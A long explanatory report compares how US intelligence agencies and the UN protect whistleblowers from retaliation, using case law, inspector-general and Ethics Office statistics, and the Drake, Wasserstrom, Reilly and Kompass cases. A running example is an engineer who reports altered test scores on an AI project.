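| What the agency must prove | In clearance cases, that it would more likely than not have acted anyway, with deference to its view of the threat | By "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have acted anyway |
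| What follows a loss | A review panel, if the inspector general convenes one, which can only recommend | A federal appeals court, which can overturn the board |

From January 2017 to March 2022, the board had too few members to decide appeals, so some employees waited years for a ruling. Still, its members do not work for the agency that the employee accuses, and the agency must obey the board's orders.

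Even civil servants who can use the board lose most of this help when the dispute is about a clearance, because of the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. The Navy had refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a civilian worker at a submarine base, and then removed him from his job for lacking one. The Court held that the board could check whether the Navy had followed proper procedure, but not whether it was right to refuse the clearance. The justices reasoned that the Constitution puts the President in charge of the armed forces and therefore of their secrets. They also saw a clearance as a prediction about how someone will behave, which outsiders are poorly placed to judge. Nobody has a right to a clearance, and the Court thought that officials should resolve doubts in favour of national security.

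Lower courts have applied *Egan* broadly. In October 2024, a federal appeals court decided *Lee v. Garland*, a case brought by an FBI intelligence officer who had lost his clearance and then his job. He argued that the bureau had acted because of his race, national origin and constitutionally protected speech. According to FEDweek, a publication for federal employees, the court held that *Egan* barred it from reviewing any of these claims. The law firm Tully Legal, in *Court Denies Judicial Review in Security Clearance Revocation Discrimination Case*, traces this deference to the President's powers under Article II of the Constitution.

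Courts have a sensible reason to defer to agencies on clearances, because a judge who wrongly restores one could give a spy access to secrets again, and may never see the intelligence that made the agency suspicious. But a reprisal claim is about the manager's motive, which courts often judge in employment cases. The agency usually answers such a claim with its assessment of the risk, so a judge can't easily test the motive without also testing that assessment. *Egan* left Congress room to provide for review, but in 2014 Congress wrote into section 3341 that nothing in the section permits or requires a court to review the agency's action or the appeal that follows.

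Intelligence employees therefore have the weakest remedy for the punishment that hurts them most. In 2006 testimony published by the Federation of American Scientists, a witness explained that losing a clearance automatically ends any federal job that requires one, and effectively shuts many intelligence staff out of their whole field. AI engineers could probably find other work more easily than career intelligence officers, but they would still lose access to the project and any chance of checking whether someone had corrected the scores.

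### The review of 190 complaints

In 2016 the office of the intelligence community's inspector general began a review of whether PPD-19 was working. Six inspectors examined how six agencies had handled complaints of reprisal: the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the National Reconnaissance Office, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the DNI's office. They interviewed staff, collected manuals and counted cases. The office halted the review in April 2017, shortly before the inspectors finished, and never published it. The Daily Beast saw internal memos and reported the review's figures in early 2018.

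The six agencies received 190 complaints of reprisal from 2010 through 2016. Their inspectors general investigated 61 of them, about a third, and ruled 57 unsubstantiated. They ruled for the employee only once, in a DIA case that took 742 days. A complaint from 2010 still had no ruling.

| Agency | Complaints | Investigated |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 62 | 13 |
| NSA | 56 | 12 |
| DIA | 50 | 19 |
| The other three together | 22 | 17 |

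The low success rate, one win in 190, does not by itself prove that inspectors general rejected good claims. Some employees who lose a promotion sincerely but wrongly blame a report they once made. Others have a different kind of complaint, and the CIA sent 21 of its 62 cases to other offices, mostly the one that handles discrimination. Some of the 190 employees also complained before they had any specific protection for an inspector general to enforce, because PPD-19 dates from October 2012 and agencies then had 270 days to certify their review processes.

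Inspectors general decided 58 of the cases and found for the employee in one. By a rough calculation, if one in ten such complaints were valid and investigators were always right, they would find for the employee in at most one of 58 cases less than 2% of the time. If only one in twenty were valid, this would happen about a fifth of the time. If the investigators were accurate, the result is therefore hard to reconcile with a sizable share of valid complaints, but it fits mostly weak complaints reasonably well.

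The inspectors' findings from the files are a better reason to doubt the 57 rejections, whatever the true share of valid claims. The agencies had no clear standard for investigating reprisal, and their inspectors general weren't sure what standard of proof applied. Most manuals covered the subject only briefly. Inspectors general measured their success mainly by the money they saved taxpayers, while a successful reprisal claim could cost the government back pay and legal fees. Rob Johnson, the office's former deputy head, told The Daily Beast that some investigators hadn't interviewed witnesses they should have, though he didn't know whether the problem was systemic.

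One of the review's six inspectors had a conflict of interest. He was a CIA officer, known by the alias James Pars, who was suing the CIA for reprisal and had not told his superiors. When Wayne Stone, the acting inspector general, found out, he sent Pars back to the CIA and stopped the project the next day. Removing Pars was reasonable, and few of his colleagues objected, but stopping the review is harder to defend. Pars was one of six inspectors and had stayed out of the interviews at the CIA, and anyone could have counted the cases again. Johnson thought one inspector could do virtually nothing to contaminate a report based on figures like these.

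Some of the review's harshest language deserves more caution, since a source told The Daily Beast that Pars wrote the memo giving complainants a "minimal chance" of a timely and complete decision. But the office's general counsel pushed in the other direction, urging at a planning meeting a quick review that would affirm that PPD-19 was working, to protect the directive under the next president.

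Pars's case shows how delay can block a claim. As deputy head of a CIA base in a war zone, he reported that his chief was leading staff on shopping and gym trips through areas under rocket fire. By his account, she made him the compound's "noise monitor" and gave him a poor review, and the CIA then sent him home four months into a one-year posting. He filed a reprisal complaint in April 2015. When he sued in December 2016, about 630 days later, the CIA's inspector general still had not ruled. Without a ruling, he could not appeal to a review panel. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, citing the sentence in PPD-19 that denies employees an enforceable right. Nobody outside the CIA can say whether his complaint about his chief was fair, but PPD-19 required only that he reasonably believed it.

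### What later figures add

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the offices of six intelligence inspectors general soon afterwards. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2020) found that the offices received 5,794 complaints in the two years to September 2018 and opened 960 investigations from them, about one for every six complaints. By August 2019 the offices had closed 873 of those investigations. The average time per case ranged from 113 days at the fastest office to 410 at the slowest. The 87 investigations still open had lasted an average of 589 days.

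These figures cover complaints of every kind, including timesheet fraud as well as reprisal, so they can't be compared with the one win in 190, but they do show how long an employee might wait. GAO also read a selection of reprisal files and found that three of the six offices did not consistently document that they had notified complainants. An employee who isn't told that her case is over may miss the 60-day deadline to request a panel. All three offices have since changed their procedures, although in August 2025 GAO was still waiting for one of them to update its manual. The inspector general of the intelligence community agreed in 2020 to set time targets for its investigations, but GAO's last published update, from March 2024, still listed that recommendation as open.

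In the six months to March 2026, the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community completed six reprisal investigations. It found five claims unsubstantiated and one partly substantiated. In the partly substantiated case, an employee of the DNI's office said that managers had withheld pay for some work and twice refused a promotion because of a protected disclosure. The investigators sent the case to the office's chief operating officer with one recommendation.

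Two of the rejected claims came from CIA employees who said the agency had punished them for disclosures, including urgent-concern complaints. Another came from a contractor who alleged that two officials had cut off access to computer systems and recommended that the main contractor end the contract. The office gives no reasons for any of the five rejections, so outsiders can't judge them. Four of the six case numbers begin with 23, which suggests that the office opened those cases in 2023 and took about two years or more to finish them.

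Review panels are even rarer. During the same six months, the office received five new requests for a panel, closed three, and had 28 under evaluation. Its only open panel was still waiting for members. At three closures every six months, the office would need well over four years to work through those 28 requests, even if nobody else applied. A former employee complained that an officer had improperly refused someone a panel. The office ruled that the former employee had no standing to use the urgent-concern procedure, but it reviewed its own handling of requests. In February 2026 it moved the work to its lawyers to get decisions sooner, so the pace may now improve.

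Nobody can say how many reprisal complaints the intelligence agencies receive today. In 2019 Congress told the intelligence community's inspector general to set up a system that would alert the office to whistleblower complaints at other agencies. The office issued guidance in 2023. It says it now relies on reports compiled by hand from "the few participating" offices among the community's 12 inspectors general, and that these reports are not timely or useful enough to meet the law's requirements. The unfinished review of 2010–2016 therefore still seems to be the broadest published count of how reprisal claims end.

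Congress has done little about reprisal recently. No section title in the intelligence part of its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) mentions whistleblowers, though one section requires training on how to report politicised analysis. In May 2026 Senator Ron Wyden proposed changing whistleblower provisions in the two acts that contain the reprisal bans. The Senate Intelligence Committee rejected his amendment by nine votes to eight, with all nine Republicans voting against it, according to its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

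### Two NSA employees

The system has worked at least once against a powerful official. An NSA employee reported wasteful spending on a conference and then accused George Ellard, the agency's own inspector general, of retaliating. The Pentagon's inspector general ruled against the employee, who asked for an External Review Panel. This was the first reprisal case to reach such a panel, which reversed the decision in 2016. The NSA's director, Mike Rogers, then fired Ellard, according to The Daily Beast.

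The panel was useful here because inspectors general from other agencies saw what the first investigator had missed or excused. But it could only make recommendations, and the outcome depended on Rogers. Irvin McCullough of the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers, said the case made other inspectors general less supportive of PPD-19, because they had expected the first person to lose a case under it to be a manager rather than an inspector general.

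Thomas Drake's case went much worse. Drake, a senior NSA executive, believed after 2001 that the agency was wasting huge sums on a data-analysis programme called Trailblazer, ignoring a cheaper alternative and spying on Americans without warrants. He told his superiors, the NSA's inspector general and congressional intelligence staff, and was a witness in the Pentagon inspector general's investigation. The investigation largely supported the criticism of Trailblazer, but the report stayed classified.

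Drake then contacted a reporter at *The Baltimore Sun*, and has always said that he gave her nothing classified. FBI agents searched his home in 2007. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten crimes, including five counts under the Espionage Act of keeping national defence information, and he faced up to 35 years in prison. The case collapsed shortly before the trial in 2011, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a computer. The judge gave him a year's probation and community service. By then he had lost his career and was working in an Apple store.

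The government did not simply prosecute Drake for using official channels, because the investigation that led to him was about leaks to the press. This all happened before PPD-19, which would have made it unlawful to demote him for talking to an inspector general but would not have covered his contact with a reporter or prevented his prosecution. Still, being a witness may have hurt him. John Crane, a former senior official in the Pentagon inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues had passed Drake's identity to the Justice Department. DeVine explains that inspectors general must normally keep a complainant's name secret, but the intelligence community's inspector general may disclose it to Justice Department officials who are deciding whether to prosecute. The secrecy rule also doesn't bind anyone outside an inspector general's office who learns the name.

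An employee who leaks to the press is unprotected and risks prosecution, because the Espionage Act makes it a crime to pass national defence information to someone who isn't entitled to it. Each count can carry up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to show that she meant to harm the country, and courts have not accepted the argument that the public needed to know. The inspector general of the intelligence community, who receives whistleblowers' complaints, also tracks leak cases centrally, and agencies must notify the inspector general's office within seven working days of opening a leak inquiry.

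The Senate committee's bill for 2027 would remove the time limit for prosecuting certain espionage offences. It would also require an agency's top lawyer to tell the intelligence committees whenever the agency refers a current or former employee to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, so that members could ask whether that person had recently filed a complaint.

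## How do UN staff report wrongdoing, and how well are they protected?

UN rules give staff stronger protection from retaliation than US intelligence employees have. If an employee makes a credible claim, the organisation has to prove that it did not punish her for reporting, and she can challenge its decisions before a tribunal. But the Secretary-General, who heads the UN, also employs its staff, issues the policy that protects them and decides what to do for those whose claims succeed. Few claims succeed. In the five years to 2025, the UN's Ethics Office, which rules on them, completed 223 initial reviews and confirmed retaliation in 14 cases, according to the yearly figures in its *Activities of the Ethics Office* (2026).

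### Why staff depend on internal justice

The UN's immunity keeps even serious accusations out of national courts. Cynthia Brzak, an American who worked for the UN refugee agency, said that its head, Ruud Lubbers, had groped her at a meeting in 2003 and that the agency retaliated when she complained. Lubbers denied it. Brzak sued in New York, but in 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of her case on grounds of immunity, so no American judge examined whether her account was true.

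Staff therefore rely on the UN's own justice system. The present system, with the two tribunals, dates from July 2009, when three General Assembly resolutions took effect, according to the *2025 Annual Report on Disciplinary Measures* (2026) from UNDP, the UN's development agency. The Assembly appoints the judges, which gives them some independence from management. But the Secretary-General is the defendant in the cases his staff bring, and he has most of the power before a dispute reaches the tribunals. Within regulations that the Assembly adopts, he hires and dismisses people, makes the detailed rules, and makes the administration's final decision when a manager rejects the Ethics Office's advice.

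It is unclear who could investigate a Secretary-General accused of wrongdoing. In 2018, the UN's Joint Inspection Unit recommended that every organisation name a channel for complaints against its head. The Secretariat answered that the UN Charter has no express provision on investigating a Secretary-General, that the question had not arisen in practice, and that only the Security Council can waive his immunity (Joint Inspection Unit, 2019). The heads of UN funds and programmes are easier to investigate because they are staff members appointed by the Secretary-General. OIOS or a special panel can investigate them, and the Secretary-General decides whether to start disciplinary proceedings.

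Suppose the director of an international AI project ordered the change to the engineer's test scores. If the director's position were like a UN programme head's, a superior could order an investigation. If it were like the Secretary-General's, the engineer could still report the order, but the report might go to people who work for the director and have no clear authority to act.

### Whom staff may tell

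The UN issued a general policy on retaliation in December 2005, in bulletin ST/SGB/2005/21, and set up the Ethics Office in 2006. António Guterres replaced the bulletin in January 2017, his first month as Secretary-General, when the UN was still facing criticism for its treatment of Anders Kompass, a senior human rights official. According to UN News' *Secretary-General Guterres approves updated UN whistleblower protection policy* (2017), the new policy covered reports of wrongdoing by contractors and non-UN peacekeepers as well as by staff, and let staff ask for a review if the Ethics Office turned them down. In *New Policy Fails to Meet Standards Required for Full US Contribution* (2017), the Government Accountability Project credited the policy with opening the tribunals to staff who seek a remedy for retaliation, but still found it too weak.

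Guterres revised the policy again on 28 November 2017 to cover consultants and individual contractors. The French text of that revision, ST/SGB/2017/2/Rev.1, is titled *Protection contre les représailles des personnes qui signalent des manquements* (2017). The UN Ethics Office's *Documents and Resources*, which includes the office's April 2026 report, still lists the revision as the current policy.

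The policy names four internal recipients for reports: OIOS, the head of human resources, the head of the department or office, and the person appointed to receive reports of sexual exploitation and abuse. The Ethics Office isn't one of them. According to its *Protection against retaliation*, it handles claims of retaliation but does not take reports of misconduct. If the engineer reported the altered scores there, as a newcomer might easily do, the office would send her elsewhere.

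Staff may not normally give outsiders internal information. The policy nevertheless protects a report to an outside person or body if it meets all of these conditions:

- The report is necessary to avoid a significant threat to public health and safety, substantive damage to the UN's operations, or violations of national or international law.
- The employee cannot use the internal channels. Either she has grounds to believe that the person she should report to would retaliate, or that person would be likely to conceal or destroy the evidence, or she has already reported the same information internally and the UN has not told her in writing within six months where the matter stands.
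- She accepts no payment or other benefit from anyone for the report.

Unlike the American rules, this exception does not limit who the outsider can be, so the university biologist whom the engineer could not consult in a US intelligence programme could qualify.

The second condition is much harder to meet than it looks. The UN has several internal offices that take reports, so a manager could argue that an employee who feared her head of department should have gone to OIOS. The six-month rule depends on whether the UN has written to her, not on whether it has acted, so a letter saying that the matter is under review would probably stop her from relying on it. She also has to judge all this alone and in advance. If the Ethics Office or a tribunal later disagrees, she has broken the rule on internal information and may lose her job for it.

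### How a retaliation claim proceeds

Protection can begin before anyone has retaliated. If OIOS thinks a report puts the employee at risk of retaliation, it can alert the Ethics Office, but only with her consent. According to the magazine UN Today, the Ethics Office may then ask senior managers to monitor her situation at work, and it stays in touch with her during the investigation to check that the measures are still effective. OIOS made ten such referrals in 2025.

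Suppose the engineer reports the altered scores to OIOS, and two months later her manager ends her contract. She has six months from the day she learns of this decision to ask the Ethics Office for protection. The office checks whether she made a protected report and whether there is a *prima facie* case, meaning that the evidence, on its face, suggests her report contributed to the decision. It aims to finish within 30 days of receiving all the information it asked for.

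If the office finds no such case, she has 30 days to appeal to the alternate chair of the Ethics Panel, which is made up of the heads of the various UN ethics offices. The Ethics Office must carry out the alternate chair's recommendations. This review is stronger than the American one, where a panel's recommendations do not bind the agency. But the reviewer comes from the same small profession as the person whose decision is under review.

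If the Ethics Office finds a *prima facie* case, it sends the matter to OIOS, which aims to finish its investigation within 120 days. Meanwhile, the office can recommend that the Secretary-General suspend the decision against her, move her to another post with her consent, or put her on leave with full pay, but she has no right to any of these.

The *burden of proof* now falls on the organisation, which must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without her report, or that it did not act to punish, intimidate or injure her. The UN's judges interpret this standard as requiring that the facts be highly probable. The UN engineer is clearly better off on this point, because a US agency defending a clearance decision only has to show that its version is more likely than not, and it also gets deference on national security.

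It is not entirely clear how much the organisation has to prove. The policy joins the two defences with "or", so either should be enough, but the UN Ethics Office's report on 2025 describes the rule with "and". The difference matters when a manager wanted revenge but also had a sound reason to end the contract, because the organisation could win that case under the policy's wording but would lose it under the office's description.

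Once OIOS reports, the Ethics Office assesses the evidence itself. If it decides that retaliation occurred, it can recommend that the head of department cancel the retaliatory decision, reinstate the employee or transfer her. Since the November 2017 revision, it can also recommend moving the person who retaliated. The head of department has 30 days to answer, and if the Ethics Office isn't satisfied, it can turn to the Secretary-General, who has another 30. The time limits add up to 210 days, far fewer than the 540 that a US case can take. But the limits for the initial review and the investigation are only targets, and the policy sets no limit on the Ethics Office's assessment.

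Neither the head of department nor the Secretary-General has to accept the recommendation. If they refuse or do nothing, the employee can challenge the refusal or inaction before the UN Dispute Tribunal, provided it directly affects the terms of her employment. She can also challenge the original decision as retaliation without going through the Ethics Office. She generally has 60 days to ask management to reconsider that decision, and then 90 days from the answer to file a case. Nothing in the policy pauses these deadlines during an Ethics Office review, so a careful employee pursues both routes at once. Either side can appeal the Dispute Tribunal's judgment to the UN Appeals Tribunal.

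Staff sometimes win retaliation cases. In 2025 the Dispute Tribunal ruled that the UN's pension fund had unlawfully ended the employment of a senior investment officer in retaliation for whistleblowing, according to the blog XUNICEF News and Views (2025). Four colleagues had earlier lost their jobs after raising concerns about a "toxic work environment" and sudden changes in the fund's investment strategy, and their cases may follow.

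A whistleblower who wins at the Dispute Tribunal may still not get their job back, because the UN can pay them instead. When the tribunal cancels a decision about an appointment, a promotion or a dismissal, it must also set a sum that the Secretary-General can pay as an alternative. Compensation normally cannot exceed two years' net base salary, and the tribunal cannot award punitive damages. In a case unrelated to whistleblowing, it cancelled the dismissal of a supply officer at the refugee agency and set the alternative at two years' salary, but the UN Appeals Tribunal (2023) reversed the judgment. An AI project with a large budget could easily afford to pay an engineer two years' salary rather than take them back.

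Contractors and consultants have less protection. The Ethics Office can't recommend that the UN extend or restore a contract beyond its scheduled end date, so a manager who wants to get rid of a consultant on a six-month contract can usually wait for it to expire.

### Shkurtaj, Wasserstrom and Reilly

Three well-known cases show where the system has failed or reached its limits. None is typical, because people whose complaints end quietly rarely become known.

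Artjon Shkurtaj, who managed operations at UNDP's office in North Korea, reported that the office was breaking the rules by making payments in hard currency and that it was keeping counterfeit dollars in its safe. In 2007 UNDP stopped employing him, and he asked the UN Ethics Office for protection. Its director, Robert Benson, saw a prima facie case of retaliation but concluded that the 2005 policy gave him no authority over UNDP, which runs its own administration. He asked UNDP to submit to his office voluntarily.

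UNDP declined and commissioned an outside review. UNDP said Shkurtaj's contract had simply expired, and in 2008 the reviewers also rejected his claim of retaliation. Benson then objected that they had not given Shkurtaj a fair chance to answer damaging findings about him. In 2010 the Dispute Tribunal awarded Shkurtaj 14 months' salary for that unfairness, but it did not rule that UNDP had retaliated.

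The UN closed part of this gap in November 2007. Separately administered agencies could set up their own ethics offices, but their staff could now take a claim further, to the head of the UN Ethics Office as chair of the new Ethics Panel. The chair has recently reversed decisions more often, with three reversals in 30 reviews from 2021 to 2024 and four in ten reviews in 2025.

An AI project with several member states could easily recreate Shkurtaj's problem. If a national laboratory or a subsidiary employed its engineers and lent them to the project, each office could sincerely conclude that someone else was responsible for them.

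James Wasserstrom's case was about whether judges can review the Ethics Office. Wasserstrom was an American official who oversaw publicly owned companies at the UN mission in Kosovo. In 2007 he told OIOS that he suspected senior officials of corruption over a planned power station. The mission closed his office, UN police detained him and searched his home and car, and guards put up his picture to keep him out of the mission's headquarters. The Ethics Office found a *prima facie* case of retaliation. OIOS then investigated and concluded that the mission had not retaliated, and the Ethics Office accepted this.

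Wasserstrom went to the Dispute Tribunal, which ruled in 2012 that the Ethics Office had failed to examine the OIOS report critically and condemned how the mission had treated him. He had asked for about $3.2 million. The tribunal awarded him $50,000 in compensation, and $15,000 in costs because the UN had abused the proceedings by withholding documents. The UN appealed, arguing that the Ethics Office only makes recommendations, which staff cannot challenge in court. In 2014 the Appeals Tribunal agreed by a majority and cancelled the compensation, leaving him with the $15,000.

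The UN's argument has some merit, since an office that only gives advice doesn't dismiss anyone, and staff can sue over the dismissal. But the legal reasoning left Wasserstrom with no answer to his main complaint, that the UN's only inquiry into the retaliation was poor.

Much of that gap seems to remain. Under the current policy, staff cannot challenge the Ethics Office's recommendations before the tribunals. The alternate chair can review a claim that the office rejects at the start, but the policy does not offer this review for a claim that, like Wasserstrom's, passes the first stage and fails after the investigation. A staff member whose claim fails this way can still challenge the original decision, but only if she filed her case in time, which probably means long before OIOS finished investigating.

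Emma Reilly's dispute with the UN lasted far longer. According to her *Witness Statement* (Reilly, 2023), she joined the UN human rights office in Geneva in January 2012, and in 2013 she handled liaison with non-governmental organisations at the branch that serves the Human Rights Council. In February that year she objected that the office was giving the Chinese government the names of activists who planned to attend the council. Some of them campaigned for the Uyghurs, a persecuted minority in China, and had relatives there.

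The two sides disagree about what happened and whether it was wrong. The human rights office said in 2017 that it confirmed an activist's attendance only when accreditation was formally under way and it was sure there was no obvious security risk. It later said it had ended the practice in 2015, but Reilly denied that it had stopped. She also said the UN had defended the practice under oath in an earlier case as something it was required to do, according to UN Watch's *Whistleblower on trial*. UN Watch is a campaign group that often criticises the UN, and it gives the UN's position only as Reilly described it.

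According to UN Watch, Reilly said the UN's entire response to her reports over ten years had been one conversation of less than five minutes between two officials. In an August 2021 open letter published by the Whistleblowing International Network (2021), her supporters wrote that the UN had never credibly investigated her disclosures, had taken away her protected status and was threatening to dismiss her. The Irish Times' *China, the UN Human Rights Office and the Irish whistleblower* reported that she received a letter of dismissal that November.

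The UN argued that it had dismissed Reilly for communicating with outsiders without permission, not for her internal reports. She contested the dismissal in *Reilly v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2023), and the UN Dispute Tribunal (2023) rejected her claim. In disciplinary cases, the judges decide whether the UN has established the facts, whether these amount to misconduct and whether the penalty is proportionate. They can uphold a penalty even if they would have chosen a milder one. On the same day, the UN Dispute Tribunal (2023) also dismissed her case about how the UN had handled her complaints of harassment and abuse of authority, one of which was against a former High Commissioner for Human Rights.

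The judgments count against Reilly's claim that her dismissal was unlawful, but they don't settle whether the office put activists in danger. A disciplinary case concerns the employee's conduct, so a tribunal can uphold her dismissal even if her original warning was correct. The same could happen to the engineer. If the project did nothing about the altered scores and she then spoke to the press, her case would probably depend on whether she had met the conditions for reporting outside the project, and a judge might not have to rerun the test.

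### What UN inspectors found in 2018

The broadest study of how these policies work is the *Review of whistle-blower policies and practices in United Nations system organizations* (Cronin and Afifi, 2018), by the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN system's independent inspectorate. It covered 28 organisations with 23 policies between them. The inspectors interviewed more than 400 people, including 17 who had reported misconduct, and received 15,862 replies to a survey of staff across the system.

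The inspectors worked with an outside expert to draw up 22 indicators of a good written policy, grouped under five criteria. No policy fully met all five criteria. Across all policies, 58.3% of the indicators were rated as fully met. Organisations did best on protection against retaliation, where all of them met the indicators at least in part. They did worst on procedures for recording and investigating reports, where only one organisation met every indicator.

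The survey matters more than the ratings, because a well-written policy can still fail. About 45% of respondents said they had seen misconduct in the previous five years, but only 47% of those had reported it. In an international survey that the inspectors cite, the median reporting rate across public and private employers was 59%. Staff who kept quiet most often said they did not trust the organisation to take meaningful action. Under the four tests, this is a doubt about *correction*, and it was more common than fear for their own *protection*.

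Only 56.5% of respondents fully agreed that they knew where to report wrongdoing, and those who did report went to their immediate supervisor much more often than to anyone else. In the UN Secretariat, a report to an immediate supervisor alone might not qualify for protection on a strict reading of the policy, because the supervisor isn't one of the four recipients it lists unless they also head the office.

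Between 2012 and 2016, staff at the 18 organisations that supplied figures made 278 formal complaints of retaliation. Ethics offices found a *prima facie* case in 62 of these complaints, and investigations confirmed retaliation in 20, or 7%. That is much higher than the rate at the US intelligence agencies, where one of 190 complaints succeeded from 2010 to 2016, though the complaints may have been quite different.

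The 278 complaints probably reflected a small part of the retaliation staff experienced. The survey's percentages imply that about 3,350 respondents had reported misconduct. Of everyone who had reported it or taken part in an audit or investigation, 12.8% said they had suffered retaliation. That makes at least about 430 people, in a survey that reached roughly a tenth of the system's staff. People with a grievance had more reason to reply, and some may have mistaken an ordinary setback for retaliation. Even so, only 40% of those who said they had suffered retaliation had reported it, and only about a quarter of those who reported it had gone to an ethics office.

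Of the 23 policies, 17 placed the burden of proof on the employer, but the inspectors saw "outright disregard" for this rule in some organisations, which investigated retaliation like any other misconduct. In practice, complainants in those organisations have to prove their case, so they lose the main advantage the UN system has over the American one.

The inspectors' case studies are the weakest evidence but the closest to the engineer's situation. Retaliation followed in all but one of the cases where someone reported a superior. Nearly a quarter of the cases had begun as disagreements over policy or procedure rather than reports of misconduct, and every one of those complainants suffered severe retaliation. The inspectors concluded that very little could protect such people, because no one had broken a rule when they spoke up. An engineer who thinks the pass mark is too lenient would have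 the same difficulty.

Cronin and Afifi made 11 recommendations, nine of them to the heads of organisations. They asked these heads for independent appeals when an ethics office rejects a claim, anonymous reporting channels, compulsory training for managers, and published accounts of what happened in each case. They also asked that organisations assess the risk of retaliation as soon as someone makes a report. The other two recommendations, to governing bodies, covered complaints against executive heads and the independence of ethics and oversight offices.

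In a collective reply in December 2018, the agencies supported most of the recommendations, often with reservations about cost, but called the inspectors' benchmarks "arguable". They disliked the plan for early protection, which they found unclear, and warned that anonymous complaints are harder to prove before the tribunals. They also objected that the review gave too much weight to people whose claims of whistleblowing had proved unfounded.

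The inspectors replied in January 2019 that each recommendation was based on at least two kinds of evidence, that none relied on the 17 personal accounts, and that organisations had had two chances to correct their ratings. They acknowledged that they had not checked the personal accounts with the employers, because doing so would have exposed the people who gave them. The agencies therefore had a fair point about these accounts, but their objection does not apply to the survey or to the count of 278 complaints, which came from the organisations.

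### The Ethics Office's figures for 2025

The UN Ethics Office now publishes its case numbers every year. They cover about 46,800 people in the Secretariat and a few other bodies, while larger agencies count their own cases. The UN Population Fund, for example, received 11 formal requests for protection in 2025 (UNFPA, 2026).

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries about retaliation | 128 | 139 | 184 | 219 | 284 |
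| Initial reviews started | 37 | 50 | 54 | 56 | 72 |
| Initial reviews completed | 34 | 45 | 40 | 55 | 49 |
| *Prima facie* cases | 3 | 11 | 3 | 12 | 10 |
| Retaliation confirmed | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Enquiries have more than doubled since 2021, but that year was probably a low point. The UN Ethics Office's *Activities of the Ethics Office* (2020) reports 204 requests related to retaliation in 2019. The rise since 2021 doesn't necessarily mean that managers are retaliating more, because staff may know the office better or trust it more. Of the 284 enquiries in 2025, 182 were requests for advice rather than claims of retaliation.

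Most claims fail at the first stage. In 2025 the office completed 49 reviews and found a *prima facie* case in 10. The same year it received ten investigation reports from OIOS, some of them on older cases, and confirmed retaliation in five. Claims that reach an investigation therefore seem to have a real chance of success. The published figures don't break down the first-stage failures by reason, such as reporting to the wrong person, being unable to link the treatment to the report, or having no case.

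The alternate chair seldom overturns the Ethics Office's decisions. Of 28 appeals from Secretariat staff in 2025, he upheld the office's decision in 17 and overturned it in two, and seven were still pending. This could mean the office's first decisions are mostly sound, or that he and the office share the same view of what counts as evidence.

The office is also falling behind. It ended 2025 with 23 initial reviews still open, up from five a year earlier. It reports that it finished every review within 30 days of receiving all the information, but the backlog could still grow because the 30 days don't start until the information is complete. Three of the five people whose claims it upheld in 2025 had applied in 2023, so they waited more than a year. If the engineer waited that long, a newer model might already have replaced the one she had warned about.

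The figures only go up to the Ethics Office's recommendations. They don't cover whether the Secretary-General or heads of department followed those recommendations, whether the five people got their jobs back, or what became of the misconduct they had reported.

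## What happened to Anders Kompass, and what did his case show?

Anders Kompass, a Swede, directed field operations at the UN human rights office in Geneva. In July 2014 he gave French diplomats a confidential UN document in which children accused French soldiers of sexual abuse. France began investigating within days. The following spring his superiors asked him to resign, suspended him and had him investigated for misconduct.

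The fullest account of the case comes from an independent panel that Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appointed in June 2015. In *Taking Action on Sexual Exploitation and Abuse by Peacekeepers*, panel members Deschamps, Jallow and Sooka (2015) describe how the UN handled the allegations. The panel held more than 130 interviews and could see any UN record it considered relevant, but it didn't investigate the abuse itself or question the children again. The text sent to the General Assembly, the United Nations' *Report of an independent review on sexual exploitation and abuse* (2016), includes a detailed chronology and identifies officials only by their posts.

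### The interviews in Bangui

French troops went to the Central African Republic in December 2013 to help stop a civil conflict. The Security Council had authorised the force, known as Sangaris, but the UN did not command it. Between 19 May and 24 June 2014, a UN human rights officer and staff of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, interviewed six boys aged 8 to 13 about events near a camp for displaced people in Bangui, the capital. The boys said that soldiers, most of them French, had abused them or other children in exchange for food or small sums of money. Some could name or describe the soldiers, and one reported ongoing abuse.

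The officer believed them and sent her notes to her boss, the head of the human rights section in the UN's peacekeeping mission. He had approved the interviews, but Chad had withdrawn its troops that spring after a UN report accused them of abuses, and he worried about offending France. So he placed the allegations inside longer reports about several countries' soldiers. The panel considered this a deliberate attempt to obscure the allegations.

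The head of the mission, Babacar Gaye, received the first findings on 1 June. His managers discussed the allegations on 4 July, and on 17 July he received a longer report and a letter from UNICEF. He did not raise the matter with the French commanders or ambassador. In August he asked for an urgent cable to UN headquarters, but nobody sent it.

The allegations got out of Bangui because the human rights officer emailed her notes to a colleague in Geneva on 26 June without telling her boss. The colleague forwarded them, and by mid-July they had reached Kompass.

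### What Kompass gave to France

On 23 July Kompass told France's deputy ambassador in Geneva about the allegations. The diplomat asked for the document, and Kompass gave him all six pages, including the names of the children, witnesses and UN staff. The French defence ministry alerted prosecutors in Paris on 29 July, and the ambassador thanked Kompass in writing the next day. French investigators were in Bangui from 1 August.

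The written detail probably led the French to act. The human rights officer says she had already warned senior French officers in May, without giving them confidential details, and the panel saw no sign that they had reacted. Her account is uncertain, because she kept no record at the time and first described the warning in writing a year later. Another UN official raised the allegations with French diplomats in New York, but only on 31 July, when prosecutors already had the case.

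On 7 August, Kompass told his supervisor, the Deputy High Commissioner for Human Rights, what he had done and gave her a copy of the notes. He had been less open two days earlier, when he wrote to the head of the human rights section in Bangui that he had informed the French "orally and informally". He did not mention that he had also given them the notes. The panel thought a full written admission would have prevented some of the later misunderstanding.

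Meanwhile, the UN was slowing the French investigation. When investigators asked to interview the human rights officer, UN lawyers invoked her immunity and proposed written questions instead. The UN then told her not to identify victims or witnesses in her answers, although its lawyers knew that France already had the names. Ban waived her immunity in July 2015, almost a year after the investigators first arrived. The panel concluded that this approach had impeded the investigation and might have deprived it of evidence.

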